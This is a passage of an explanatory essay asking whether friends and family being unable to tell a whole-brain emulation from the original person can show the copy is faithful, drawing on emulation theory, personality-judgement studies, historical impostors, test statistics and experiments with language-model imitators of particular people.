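# Whether behavioural indistinguishability can establish that a whole-brain emulation is a faithful copy of a person

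## What is a faithful copy of a person, and how could one be recognised?

Whole-brain emulation, often called "uploading" in popular writing, is a proposed technology for copying a person's mind by copying the brain. The emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain, built from a scan, that reproduces the brain's internal workings at some level of detail as well as the behaviour they produce. The best-known technical treatment is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that is usually called the Roadmap, after its subtitle. It divides the work into three parts: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running that very large model on a computer.

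Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, regard high-resolution microscopy as the most foreseeable route to whole-brain emulation. Technicians chemically fix the tissue of a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each section, typically with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses through which they signal to each other. The connectome does not specify how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires, so modellers have to estimate such properties from cell shape, chemical labelling or recordings of living brains. A computer then updates the state of every modelled neuron from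 moment to moment, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

Nobody has built a human emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as roundworms and fruit flies. In humans, the largest volume imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons) mentions a basic human-scale model that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time, but no such model can contain an actual person's wiring, because nobody has mapped it. Even Asimov Press' optimistic essay *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first human brain on a computer a few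 decades away.

The procedure makes a finished copy hard to check. The scan destroys the brain tissue, so judges cannot compare the copy with the living original and must rely on their memories of the person or on measurements made beforehand. A scan that left the brain intact would remove this difficulty, but Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга*, a Russian news article of September 2026, reports a scientific review's finding that no method can yet image a living human brain in the necessary detail. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders also need only a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which those parts change, and need not understand how the parts together produce a memory or a temperament. So an engineer could not confirm that a childhood memory had survived by finding it in the model. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers cannot yet,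 in general, tell what the firing of neurons means.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern laptop run games written for an old console by reproducing the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware. A simulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, reproduces a system's outward behaviour but need not reproduce the process that causes it. Linssen and Koene illustrate the difference with weather forecasts. One program might predict tomorrow's temperature from statistics of the preceding days, while another calculates the movement of air in the atmosphere. The two may give the same forecast for tomorrow, but the program that models the mechanism is more likely to be right about weather unlike any on record.

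Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction into symbols in a footnote. A system S has a state x(t) at each moment t. It receives inputs I, its state changes by a rule f, and a further rule g turns the state into an output O that the outside world can observe:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

For a brain, x might comprise the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse, I the signals from the senses, and O speech and movement. Let T be a second system with its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. T simulates S if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Put more explicitly, there must be a one-to-one translation h from the states of T to the states of S such that

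h(F(I, X)) = f(I, h(X))

Updating T and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then updating S. The outputs then agree because the inner processes do, not because somebody chose G to make them agree.

A simple example shows how much the two conditions can differ. Suppose a machine repeatedly counts from 0 to 3 and lights a lamp on odd numbers. A second machine has only a switch that flips at each tick and lights a lamp when it is up. The lamps stay in step forever, but the machines' states cannot be matched one-to-one, because the first machine has four and the second has two. Now suppose the first machine also has a button that stops it if pressed on 3 and otherwise does nothing. The second machine cannot reproduce this, because its switch is up on both 1 and 3, but an observer who never presses the button on 3 will never detect the difference.

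The footnote is slightly inconsistent. Its wording requires similar outputs, but its inequality, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, limits the difference between states. Read literally, the inequality would require even a simulation to track the original's hidden states, which blurs the contrast that Sandberg and Bostrom draw in their main text. Zanichelli and colleagues restate the definition in terms of outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on someone's diary. It could convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either draw on the stored memory or report that there was none.

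Taken strictly, the definition also demands too much. Two copies of a chaotic system that differ even slightly at the start will diverge, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker requirement, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the model develops in a way the original could have. Under this requirement, a faithful copy only has to give an answer that the person might have given. A single mismatch between copy and original therefore proves little without some idea of how much the original varied.

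Deciding what belongs in the state x is harder. The Roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the Roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is feasible only if there is what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details make no difference to what happens above it. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the necessary level as an open empirical question, so for now "the same internal dynamics" can only mean the same at the level the modeller has chosen.

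A test of whether T is a good copy of S can compare the outputs O or the internal rule f. One of the two standards proposed for emulations of people compares outputs, and the other compares the internal rule.

### The Roadmap's levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out several levels of success for whole-brain emulation, from collecting data to the survival of the person.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
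|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the scan has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep |
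| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Acceptance in a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind that the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

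Levels 1 and 2 consist only of data, with no running emulation. An emulation at level 4 would talk and learn as people do without being a copy of any particular person.

Level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale is the first to concern a particular individual. The emulation's activity must resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other brain, and the emulation should retain most of the original's memories and skills. If the original is an animal, people who know it should be able to recognise it. The first condition is only comparative, so an emulation could meet it and still be a poor copy, just as a portrait can resemble its sitter more than it resembles anyone else and still be a poor likeness. An emulation that retained most of the memories could also lack some that the person or their family would consider essential.

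Level 6a requires the emulation to fill a social role, for example by doing everything that some human job involves. How demanding this is depends on the role. Sandberg and Bostrom give a "personalized Turing test" as the limiting case. In the original Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the personalised version, the judges are outsiders who know the emulated person, and the emulation passes if they cannot tell whether responses come from it or from the original.

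Sandberg and Bostrom called levels 6a to 6c poorly understood and hard to turn into measurable criteria, and concentrated on levels 1 to 5. They did not claim to know whether success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve the higher levels, but they suggested that a running model of sufficiently fine resolution would meet some or all of the other criteria, assuming that a person's mental life depends wholly on what is physically there. Under that assumption, a correct person can be inferred from a correct mechanism. The personalised Turing test invites the reverse inference, from a convincing person to a correct mechanism. The test is near the top of the scale, but its judges see only responses, which a system could produce without meeting any of the lower criteria.

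### Two standards

The friends-and-family test uses the limiting case of level 6a as the standard for a faithful copy. An emulation passes if people who know the person well cannot tell its responses from the person's. In the notation above, the judges compare outputs, and only for the inputs they happen to supply, namely the questions they think to ask and the situations in which they meet the copy.

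A standard of this kind is attractive in practice because it requires no theory of the brain. Luke Muehlhauser adopted one when he interviewed the neuroscientist Randal Koene for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advanced AI research organisation. He defined whole-brain emulation as success at level 6a, expressly to set aside consciousness and personal identity. Koene was less interested in the label than in a gap in the Roadmap, which he said dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not address how to work out the functions performed by an unknown system, or "black box". In his view, that problem makes it necessary to ask what would count as a satisfactory emulation.

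In structural validation, experts compare an emulation's internal components and activity with measurements taken from the original brain. They infer whether the model changes as the brain did from samples of the state x, such as recordings of firing neurons, and from images of the anatomy, so they do not observe f directly either. For humans the samples would be sparse. Schons estimates that about 0% of a human brain's neurons have been recorded at single-cell resolution, compared with about 80% for larval zebrafish.

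The two ways of judging led to different conclusions in a dispute in March 2026. Eon Systems, a start-up, released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fly. The system contained a model of the fly's brain with about 140,000 simplified neurons. But as the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains, the brain model only issued a few commands, such as "go forward" or "groom", to a body program that could already carry them out. A short list of rules in place of the brain model would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues more generally that validating an emulation means testing whether it corresponds to the original, not how well it performs a task. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants to see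 the modelled neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the living fly's, but admits that the field has not agreed on a full list of success criteria.

Both standards are ways of estimating fidelity, the degree to which an emulation matches the original person in memories, traits, skills and internal dynamics. A copy is faithful if its fidelity is high enough. Fidelity is different from quality. On Linssen and Koene's account, the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic, and a copy that read fluently would be less faithful.

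A model could also qualify as an emulation without being a faithful copy of the person. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for an emulation, including an accurate connectome and connections that can grow and be pruned, but add that a model could meet them all and still be inaccurate. Linssen and Koene describe how this might happen. If the software tracing the scan overlooks synapses, it could erase or distort memories, with an effect like amnesia. By contrast, the diary-trained language model may sound like the person while reproducing nothing of the brain.

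Linssen and Koene would combine the two kinds of evidence in one battery, measuring network activity alongside standard psychological tests and questions about personal memories. They call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity, because no agreed set of tests exists and nobody has established which scores would be good enough. They also expect a person's goals and personality to shift after the loss of a biological body. A relative who noticed such a change could not easily tell a faulty copy from an accurate one reacting to its new circumstances, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing directly after the procedure. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, so their agreement with it about looking inside the model is not independent support.

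### Fidelity, consciousness and identity

Discussions of uploading often conflate three questions: whether the copy is faithful, whether it is conscious, and whether it is the same person as the original. The Roadmap separates out the last two as levels 6b and 6c. An emulation meets level 6b if it has experiences, and they are of the same kind that the original brain would have produced. It meets level 6c if it is the original person or a surviving continuer of that person, so that someone about to be scanned would have reason to care about its future as their own.

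Philosophers distinguish being numerically identical, or one and the same individual, from being exactly alike. If a computer ran the same model twice, then at the moment they started the two emulations would be equally faithful and would pass or fail the same tests, but two individuals cannot both be numerically identical to one person. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, makes this point with an imagined patient, C, whose mind ends up in three places. The resulting minds may closely resemble C's without being numerically identical to C. Identity can also survive a loss of fidelity. A man who loses ten years of memories in an accident corresponds poorly to his earlier self, but his family still takes him to be the same man.

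Sandberg and Bostrom held that the levels up to 6a do not depend on any strong metaphysical assumption, whereas 6b assumes that quite different physical systems can have the same mental states. This is why fidelity is treated on its own, since people who disagree about the nature of consciousness can still agree on whether a copy remembers a wedding, or whether its neurons fire as the original's did. The separation is incomplete, however, because a patient who hopes to survive by being emulated wants to know more than whether the copy is accurate. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) argues that success in medical uses would include preserving a subjective sense of self, and that the choice of criteria and measurements then depends on assumptions in the philosophy of mind. What follows is still mainly about accuracy, which people who knew the original are best placed to begin judging without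 equipment.

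## How well can friends and family tell a person from a substitute?

A husband and wife share memories that nobody else has and nobody wrote down. She can ask a copy of him what he whispered to her at her mother's funeral. A neuroscientist with a complete recording of his brain activity would not think to ask this and could not check the answer. She has also learned his habits and manner over many years, such as how long he pauses before an apology and what sort of joke he would never make, so she may notice that something is wrong before she can say what it is.

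These advantages make relatives the obvious judges, but they do not show how accurately relatives judge. One can measure that by testing them on cases with known answers and counting their errors. A judge makes a false acceptance by taking a substitute for the person, and a false rejection by taking the person, or a faithful copy, for a substitute.

### What acquaintances know

Most research on this concerns personality. People fill in a questionnaire about themselves, an acquaintance fills in a similar one about them, and researchers correlate the two sets of ratings. A correlation of 0 means that one set does not help predict the other, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples covering 44,178 people. The table gives the average correlation between self-ratings and a single acquaintance's ratings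 for four of the five broad traits that most personality psychologists use.

| Trait | Family member | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .14 | .08 |
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .24 | .22 |
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .20 | .12 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .23 | .09 |

Family members do best throughout. Colleagues, who may see someone every working day, are hardly better than strangers at judging emotional stability, and Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters much more than frequent contact. Even the highest correlation, .48, is modest, since it means that the two sets of ratings share about 23% of their variation.

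Much of the shortfall comes from the quirks of individual raters. When Connelly and Ones corrected for disagreement between raters, the family correlations rose to between .80 and .91, roughly how closely the pooled ratings of an unlimited number of such relatives would match the person's own. Real families are smaller, but pooling even a few ratings helps. Connelly and Ones calculate that a pooled rating reaches the usual standard of reliability (.80) with five raters if any two of them correlate at .45, and with ten if they correlate at .30. Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, found closer agreement, between .63 and .72 for every broad trait except openness, in 1,554 reports on 921 people. Their participants were volunteers, though, and may have turned to friends who knew them unusually well.

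People can also be wrong about themselves, so agreement with a self-rating is an imperfect measure of how well others know them. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, used recordings of daily life as an independent measure. They had 80 students wear a small recorder for four days. It recorded for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, and the students could not tell when. Research assistants coded the recordings for 20 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and watching television. Each student and up to three people who knew the student well, mostly friends and parents, had rated how much the student did these things compared with the average person.

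The students' own ratings correlated on average .26 with what the recorder picked up, and so did the pooled ratings of their acquaintances. A single friend's ratings correlated at .23. A separate group of 61 people had expected the students to be better judges of themselves than their acquaintances were on nearly everything. The correlations are low partly because the recording covered only four days and missed silent behaviour. It yielded about two and a half hours of usable sound per student, which a spouse might hear in a day or two.

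Relatives and the person also know different things. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people judge themselves better on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others judge them better on traits that carry a strong social value. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she reported that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality. People close to them gave generous ratings, but still rated the cleverest and best-looking highest. This generosity does not extend to every trait. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found almost no average difference between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings on the five broad personality traits.

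If Vazire is right, a family would probably notice if a copy were less intelligent than the original, but might miss the loss of a private fear that the original rarely showed. Asking the copy would not reliably reveal the loss, because the accuracy of its answers about its inner life depends on the accuracy of the copying, which is what the test is meant to check.

Recognising people is a different task from rating them, so a mother who misjudges her son's extraversion may still know his step on the stairs. She can also compare the copy with her own earlier impression of him, which is a better test than comparing her opinion with somebody else's. Figures in Connelly and Ones imply that one observer's ratings of the same person, made less than a year apart, correlate at a little over .8. At that level, the two ratings typically differ by more than half a standard deviation. If a copy's anxiety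 had risen by half a standard deviation, from the population average to about the 69th percentile, the change would therefore not stand out in one relative's ratings.

### Accepting an impostor

Roger Tichborne, heir to an English baronetcy, sailed from Rio de Janeiro in April 1854 in a ship that sank, apparently with everyone aboard. His mother advertised for news of him as far away as Australia, and in 1866 a butcher from Wagga Wagga known as Thomas Castro claimed to be Roger. Lady Tichborne accepted him as soon as she saw his face, and did not change her mind when Roger's childhood tutor called him an impostor. The family's solicitor and doctor also accepted him, as did several soldiers who had served with Roger. Castro knew what fishing tackle Roger had used, and Roger's former valet testified that Castro remembered the name of a dog that Roger and the valet had adopted in South America.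 They all accepted him even though Roger had been slim and Castro weighed almost 300 pounds.

The Claimant, as the press and public called him, did much worse on things that Roger would almost certainly have known. He neither spoke nor understood French, which Roger had grown up speaking, and he could not say who Virgil was, although Roger had spent three years at a Jesuit school. Before leaving England, Roger had given a sealed package to the steward of the estate. The Claimant at first could not remember what was in it, and later swore that it held instructions in case Roger's cousin was pregnant by him. The steward testified that it concerned the disposal of property.

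Other evidence against the Claimant did not depend on anyone recognising him. A schoolfriend described Roger's tattoos, which the Claimant lacked, and the records of an Australian cattle station suggested he was Arthur Orton, a butcher's son from London. A civil jury rejected his claim in 1872, and a criminal jury convicted him of perjury in 1874. Most commentators accept the verdict, though a few still think he may have been Roger.

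The Claimant won people over with memories that others could have supplied. The family suspected that an old servant of Roger's uncle had supplied them. The servant had joined the Claimant in Sydney and travelled to England with him. When the Claimant's memory failed, his barrister blamed the shipwreck and the days in an open boat. Someone sympathetic to an emulation could similarly blame its mistakes on the scan or the loss of a body.

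Martin Guerre's case involved much longer contact. Guerre, a French peasant, left his wife, Bertrande de Rols, and their son in the 1540s. Some years later Arnaud du Tilh arrived in the village, claimed to be Guerre, and lived with Bertrande and the boy for three years. Guerre's uncle eventually accused him of imposture. The villagers disagreed about who he was, and only the real Guerre's return during the trial settled the matter. The court had du Tilh executed in 1560. Historians still argue over whether Bertrande was deceived or a willing accomplice. If she knew, her three years with du Tilh are not evidence of how well she could recognise her husband.

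Du Tilh's judges were eventually able to compare him with the man he impersonated, but a destructive scan would leave no original to compare with the emulation. Both cases are also famous because the impostor was caught. Impostors who are never caught leave no such record, so history shows that friends and family can accept the wrong person, but not how often they do.

Experiments with artificial voices have measured how often listeners are fooled, though a voice is only one small part of a person's manner. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, had listeners judge recordings of real people and AI-generated clones of their voices. Listeners took the clone and the real voice for the same speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly identified artificial voices as artificial about 60% of the time. Queen Mary University of London's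 *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* also reports that voice clones can sound as realistic as human recordings. However, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classified both real and artificial voices better than chance, and did the same with faces.

Listeners in these experiments answered two different questions, whether a recording was artificial and whether it sounded like the speaker. A friends-and-family test is about the second, and someone can hear that a recording is artificial and still think it sounds exactly like the speaker. The listeners also weren't relatives. A daughter who has heard her father speak for thousands of hours would probably do better, but we can't work out how much better from these listeners' scores. She could also judge by his choice of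 words, unless the voice came from a program that imitated that too.

### Rejecting the real person

In the Capgras delusion, a patient believes that an impostor who looks the same has replaced someone close, usually a spouse or parent. The French psychiatrists Joseph Capgras and Jean Reboul-Lachaux described it in 1923, in a woman who insisted that doubles had replaced her family. It can accompany schizophrenia, dementia or a brain injury. The patient can see the resemblance and may admit that every feature is right.

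A common explanation of the Capgras delusion is that recognising a face and responding to it emotionally depend on partly separate processes. People's skin normally sweats slightly more when they see a familiar face than when they see a stranger's, but in the 1990s psychologists found that this difference was missing in several Capgras patients. On this account, a patient sees his father's face, feels none of the usual emotion, and concludes that the man is somebody else. At least one patient who rejected his parents when he saw them accepted them on the telephone, which suggests that the fault can be confined to sight. The missing response is probably not the whole explanation, because some people with other brain injuries lose it and never develop the delusion. Many psychologists therefore assume that something is also wrong with how patients weigh implausible beliefs.

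The delusion is rare, and experimenters could screen judges for it. It is relevant because the father whom a patient rejects really is the father, and inspecting him closely does not change the patient's mind. Healthy judges might react similarly if they met an emulation through a loudspeaker or an unfamiliar robotic body. A widow could find every answer correct and still not feel that she was with her husband. It would then be hard to tell whether she had detected a defect in the emulation of his brain or was reacting to the equipment. Judges could also mistakenly accept a substitute, as Lady Tichborne's immediate certainty shows.

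### Motive and blinding

Lady Tichborne had recently lost her younger son when she accepted the Claimant's letter as being from her elder son. Almost all the rest of the family rejected him, and they had an infant heir and estates worth more than £20,000 a year to protect. Most of Arthur Orton's relatives failed to recognise the Claimant as Arthur, and it later emerged that he had paid them. An emulation would divide people in much the same way. A widow may want her husband back, while his children may lose their inheritance if a court accepts the copy as their father.

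The usual remedy is blinding, in which judges are not told which replies come from the person and which from the copy. This works well against a hostile judge, such as an heir who wants the copy to fail, because he does not know which replies to condemn. A paired design, in which judges must always pick one of two replies as the person's, helps further because a general readiness to believe or disbelieve cannot shift their score.

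Blinding protects much less against a judge, such as the person's widow, who wants the copy to pass. The copy passes when judges do no better than chance, so she can help it by guessing. A tired or inattentive judge has the same effect unintentionally. Designers of drug trials face this problem when they try to show that a new drug works as well as an old one, because a careless trial can hide a real difference between the two. They call a trial's ability to detect such a difference "assay sensitivity". Experimenters could check for it in an emulation test by mixing in replies from the person's brother, or from a deliberately damaged copy. Judges who miss these substitutes give no useful evidence about the copy.

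### Why a score at chance level proves little

Suppose that friends take part in 40 trials. In each trial a friend reads two replies, one from the person and one from the copy, and picks the one he thinks is the person's. The friends are right 20 times, exactly what guessing would produce on average. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with this score, is approximately

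0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.5 ± 0.155

or about 35% to 65%. The friends may be guessing, but they may also be able to pick out the original in nearly two trials out of three and have had an unlucky day. A conventional test is not much help either. It would take 26 correct answers out of 40 to reject guessing at the 5% level, and friends with a true accuracy of 60% would score that high only about one time in three. A small trial therefore favours the copy.

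Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The experimenters first choose a margin, say 5 percentage points either side of chance, and then ask whether the results rule out every accuracy beyond it. Accuracy below 45% has to be ruled out as well as accuracy above 55%, because friends who regularly mistook the copy for the original would also be telling the two apart. If the friends' true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of independent trials needed for an 80% chance of success is

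n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% significance level at each limit, and 1.282 to the 20% risk of an inconclusive result, split between the two limits. The variance of a single guess is 0.25. A margin of 10 points reduces the number of guesses needed to about 215, but a pass could then establish at most that friends pick out the original less than 60% of the time.

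Few people have hundreds of close acquaintances, so each judge would have to take part in many trials. A judge's trials are not independent, because a friend who has noticed one telltale habit will use it again. If 20 friends each complete 43 trials, and the correlation between any two results from the same friend is 0.05, the 860 trials are equivalent to 860 / (1 + 42 × 0.05), or about 277, independent trials.

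An average can also hide a judge who reliably tells the person from the copy. Suppose that 19 of the 20 judges guess and are right half the time, while the twentieth, the person's sister, is right every time. The average accuracy is 52.5%, which is within the 5-point margin. Experimenters would have to report each judge's score as well as the average, and find out what any consistently successful judge has noticed.

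### A fair protocol

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the idea of "falsifiable design" from the writer Nick Szabo, who holds that designers of an untested technology should list their untested assumptions and plan experiments that could prove those assumptions wrong. Applied to the friends-and-family test, this means deciding what would count as failure before anyone meets the copy.

1. Before the scan, each judge writes down questions about private events, with the answers, and gives them to an independent organiser. The questions should concern things that appear in no letter, photograph or message. Judges do not discuss them with the person or with each other.
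2. The organiser puts a random half of the questions to the person and records the replies. The copy later answers the other half. This shows how often the person himself gets such questions right, since spouses misremember and a faithful copy should forget what he had forgotten. It also prevents the copy from passing by remembering the rehearsal instead of the event.
3. Judges compare a reply from the person with a reply from the copy and say which is the person's. If the original is still alive, both can answer the same new questions under the same conditions. If not, each pair has to consist of recorded and new replies to different questions.
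4. The organiser conceals the source of each reply, evens out delays and removes any mention of the scan. Replies from the brother or the damaged copy appear at random among the rest.
5. The number of trials, the margin, the length of the sessions and the treatment of individual scores are all fixed and published in advance.

Typed replies are the easiest to blind, but they remove most of the manner that relatives notice. Connelly and Ones found that two strangers' ratings of someone's extraversion correlated at .23 when they had only text and .48 when they could see and hear the person. Video restores manner, but a badly animated mouth may give the copy away. One solution would be to show both through the same animated face, driven by the person's recorded movements in one case and the emulation's in the other.

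What friends and family ask matters as much as the medium. Connelly and Ones use a model by the psychologist David Funder, in which an observer can judge a trait accurately only if the person does something that expresses it and the observer is able to see it, notices it and interprets it correctly. A calm conversation about old holidays won't show whether the copy has kept the original's temper. Some sessions should therefore include a disagreement, a boring task or bad news, and the person should be recorded in similar situations before the scan for comparison.

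Fixing the test's duration in advance prevents either side from stopping when the results favour it. A sceptic who may continue until the copy makes a mistake will always get one, because the person would eventually have made one too, and a sponsor who may stop at any time can do so while the copy is doing well. Longer tests reveal more, but the copy keeps having new experiences while the recordings of the person stay the same. After a year, some of the differences a friend noticed would be ordinary changes that anyone might go through, and no recording could show how the original would have changed.

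## Can a system that copies no brain pass as a particular person?

Passing the friends-and-family test is good evidence of a copied brain only if systems that copy no brain usually fail. The most likely alternative explanation for a pass is an imitator, such as the diary-trained language model, which reproduces a person's behaviour from records of it without modelling the person's brain.

In 2012 the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposed imitation of this kind as a route to uploading. Her Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment is named after the transhumanist movement she helped to found. Its hypothesis is that sufficiently detailed data about a person (a "mindfile"), combined with suitable software ("mindware"), would produce a conscious analogue of that person. The mindfile is a database of the person's digitised interactions, built without scanning the brain. Expert psychologists assess the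 person by reviewing those interactions, assess the software by interviewing it, and compare the results.

This design cannot detect what is missing from the database, because the psychologists judge the software against the same database it draws on. If a man never mentioned his dead brother in any message, the software would not mention the brother either, and the psychologists would find a perfect match.

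Rothblatt expected the experiment to take decades, and Terasem does not appear to have published a verdict from any panel. She told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that existing chatbots were "very gross forms of mindware" that needed improving. An essay in Terasem's journal (2023) said that advances were still needed, including better ways to document human personality. An article on mindfiles and mindware, subtitled "Where are we on the path?", appeared in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025).

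Other researchers have run the kinds of test that Terasem has not reported, and some of their audiences were much harder to fool than others. A program may pass as human, or convince strangers that it is a particular person, without being able to deceive that person's family for months.

### Passing as somebody

Programs can already pass as human in short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave language models Turing's original test. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play. In an earlier test by the same researchers, the best version of GPT-4 passed 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people.

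GPT-4.5's character was fictional, so its success is not evidence that it could copy anyone in particular. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, therefore treats human-likeness and fidelity to a target person as separate properties. He also proposes a measure of how well judges can tell two candidates apart:

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

The advantage is 0 if judges are right half the time, as they would be by guessing, and 1 if they are always right or always wrong. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so they were right in 27% and their advantage was 0.46. As in an equivalence test, a result this far from chance would count against a copy, even though the judges were mostly wrong.

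In an early attempt to imitate a particular person, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This further training was meant to make its output resemble his writing. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Their 425 participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

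*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes a test in which 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answers from a model's. They were right 51% of the time, while the Schwitzgebels and Strasser, who ran the test, had expected 80%. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts. The 98 participants with no background in philosophy scored near chance, although their task sounds easier because they only had to say which answer came from a real philosopher.

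To see what 51% means, suppose that an expert recognises Dennett's answer with certainty in a proportion p of cases and guesses in the rest. Then

p + (1 − p)/5 = 0.51

and p is about 0.39. On this simple model, the experts recognised Dennett in about four cases out of ten.

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, concludes from the result that these models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for non-specialists. This overstates the result, because participants only read single answers and could not object to an argument or ask a follow-up question. The experts also knew Dennett mainly through his published work, which was the model's training material.

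In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imitated a private person instead. A volunteer gave them some 72,000 private messages spanning about ten years, which they used to build five imitators with a small language model. Some were fine-tuned on the messages, some looked up relevant old messages before replying, and some combined both methods. Five strangers read a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and background, then ranked the volunteer's real replies and the five imitations by how likely each was to come from the volunteer.

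The strangers significantly preferred one imitator's replies to the real ones. So an imitator has passed as a particular person to strangers, though only with five judges and single written replies. The judges had little information beyond the profile, so they could only pick whichever reply sounded plausible for someone fitting it.

### Predicting a person's answers

Researchers can also test an imitator without judges, by asking it and the person the same questions and counting how often their answers agree. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer asked each of them about their life and opinions for about two hours. In the paper's first version, imitators built from the interviews matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running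 American questionnaire, 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

The researchers have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. They withheld each person's answer to the question being predicted and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table gives the proportion of survey answers each method got right.

| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
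|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Imitator given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Imitator given the interview | 69.4% |
| Imitator given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personal records clearly helped, and the best of these imitators closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing from demographics and matching the person's own consistency. But expressing scores as a percentage of that consistency makes them look more impressive than they are. The best imitator scores 92%, while a program that gave everyone the most common answer, without using any information about the individual, would score 75%.

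The benefit of personal records also depended on the task. Park and colleagues' participants played games in which they divided or risked real money. The imitators predicted these choices no better from interviews and survey answers than from age, sex and other demographic facts.

Researchers often call an imitator built from someone's survey answers a "digital twin". In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions. On questions held back for testing, the twins matched people's answers 87% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again.

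Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and luxury goods, and compared 164 kinds of response with the twins'. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between twin and human, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale's range. A twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

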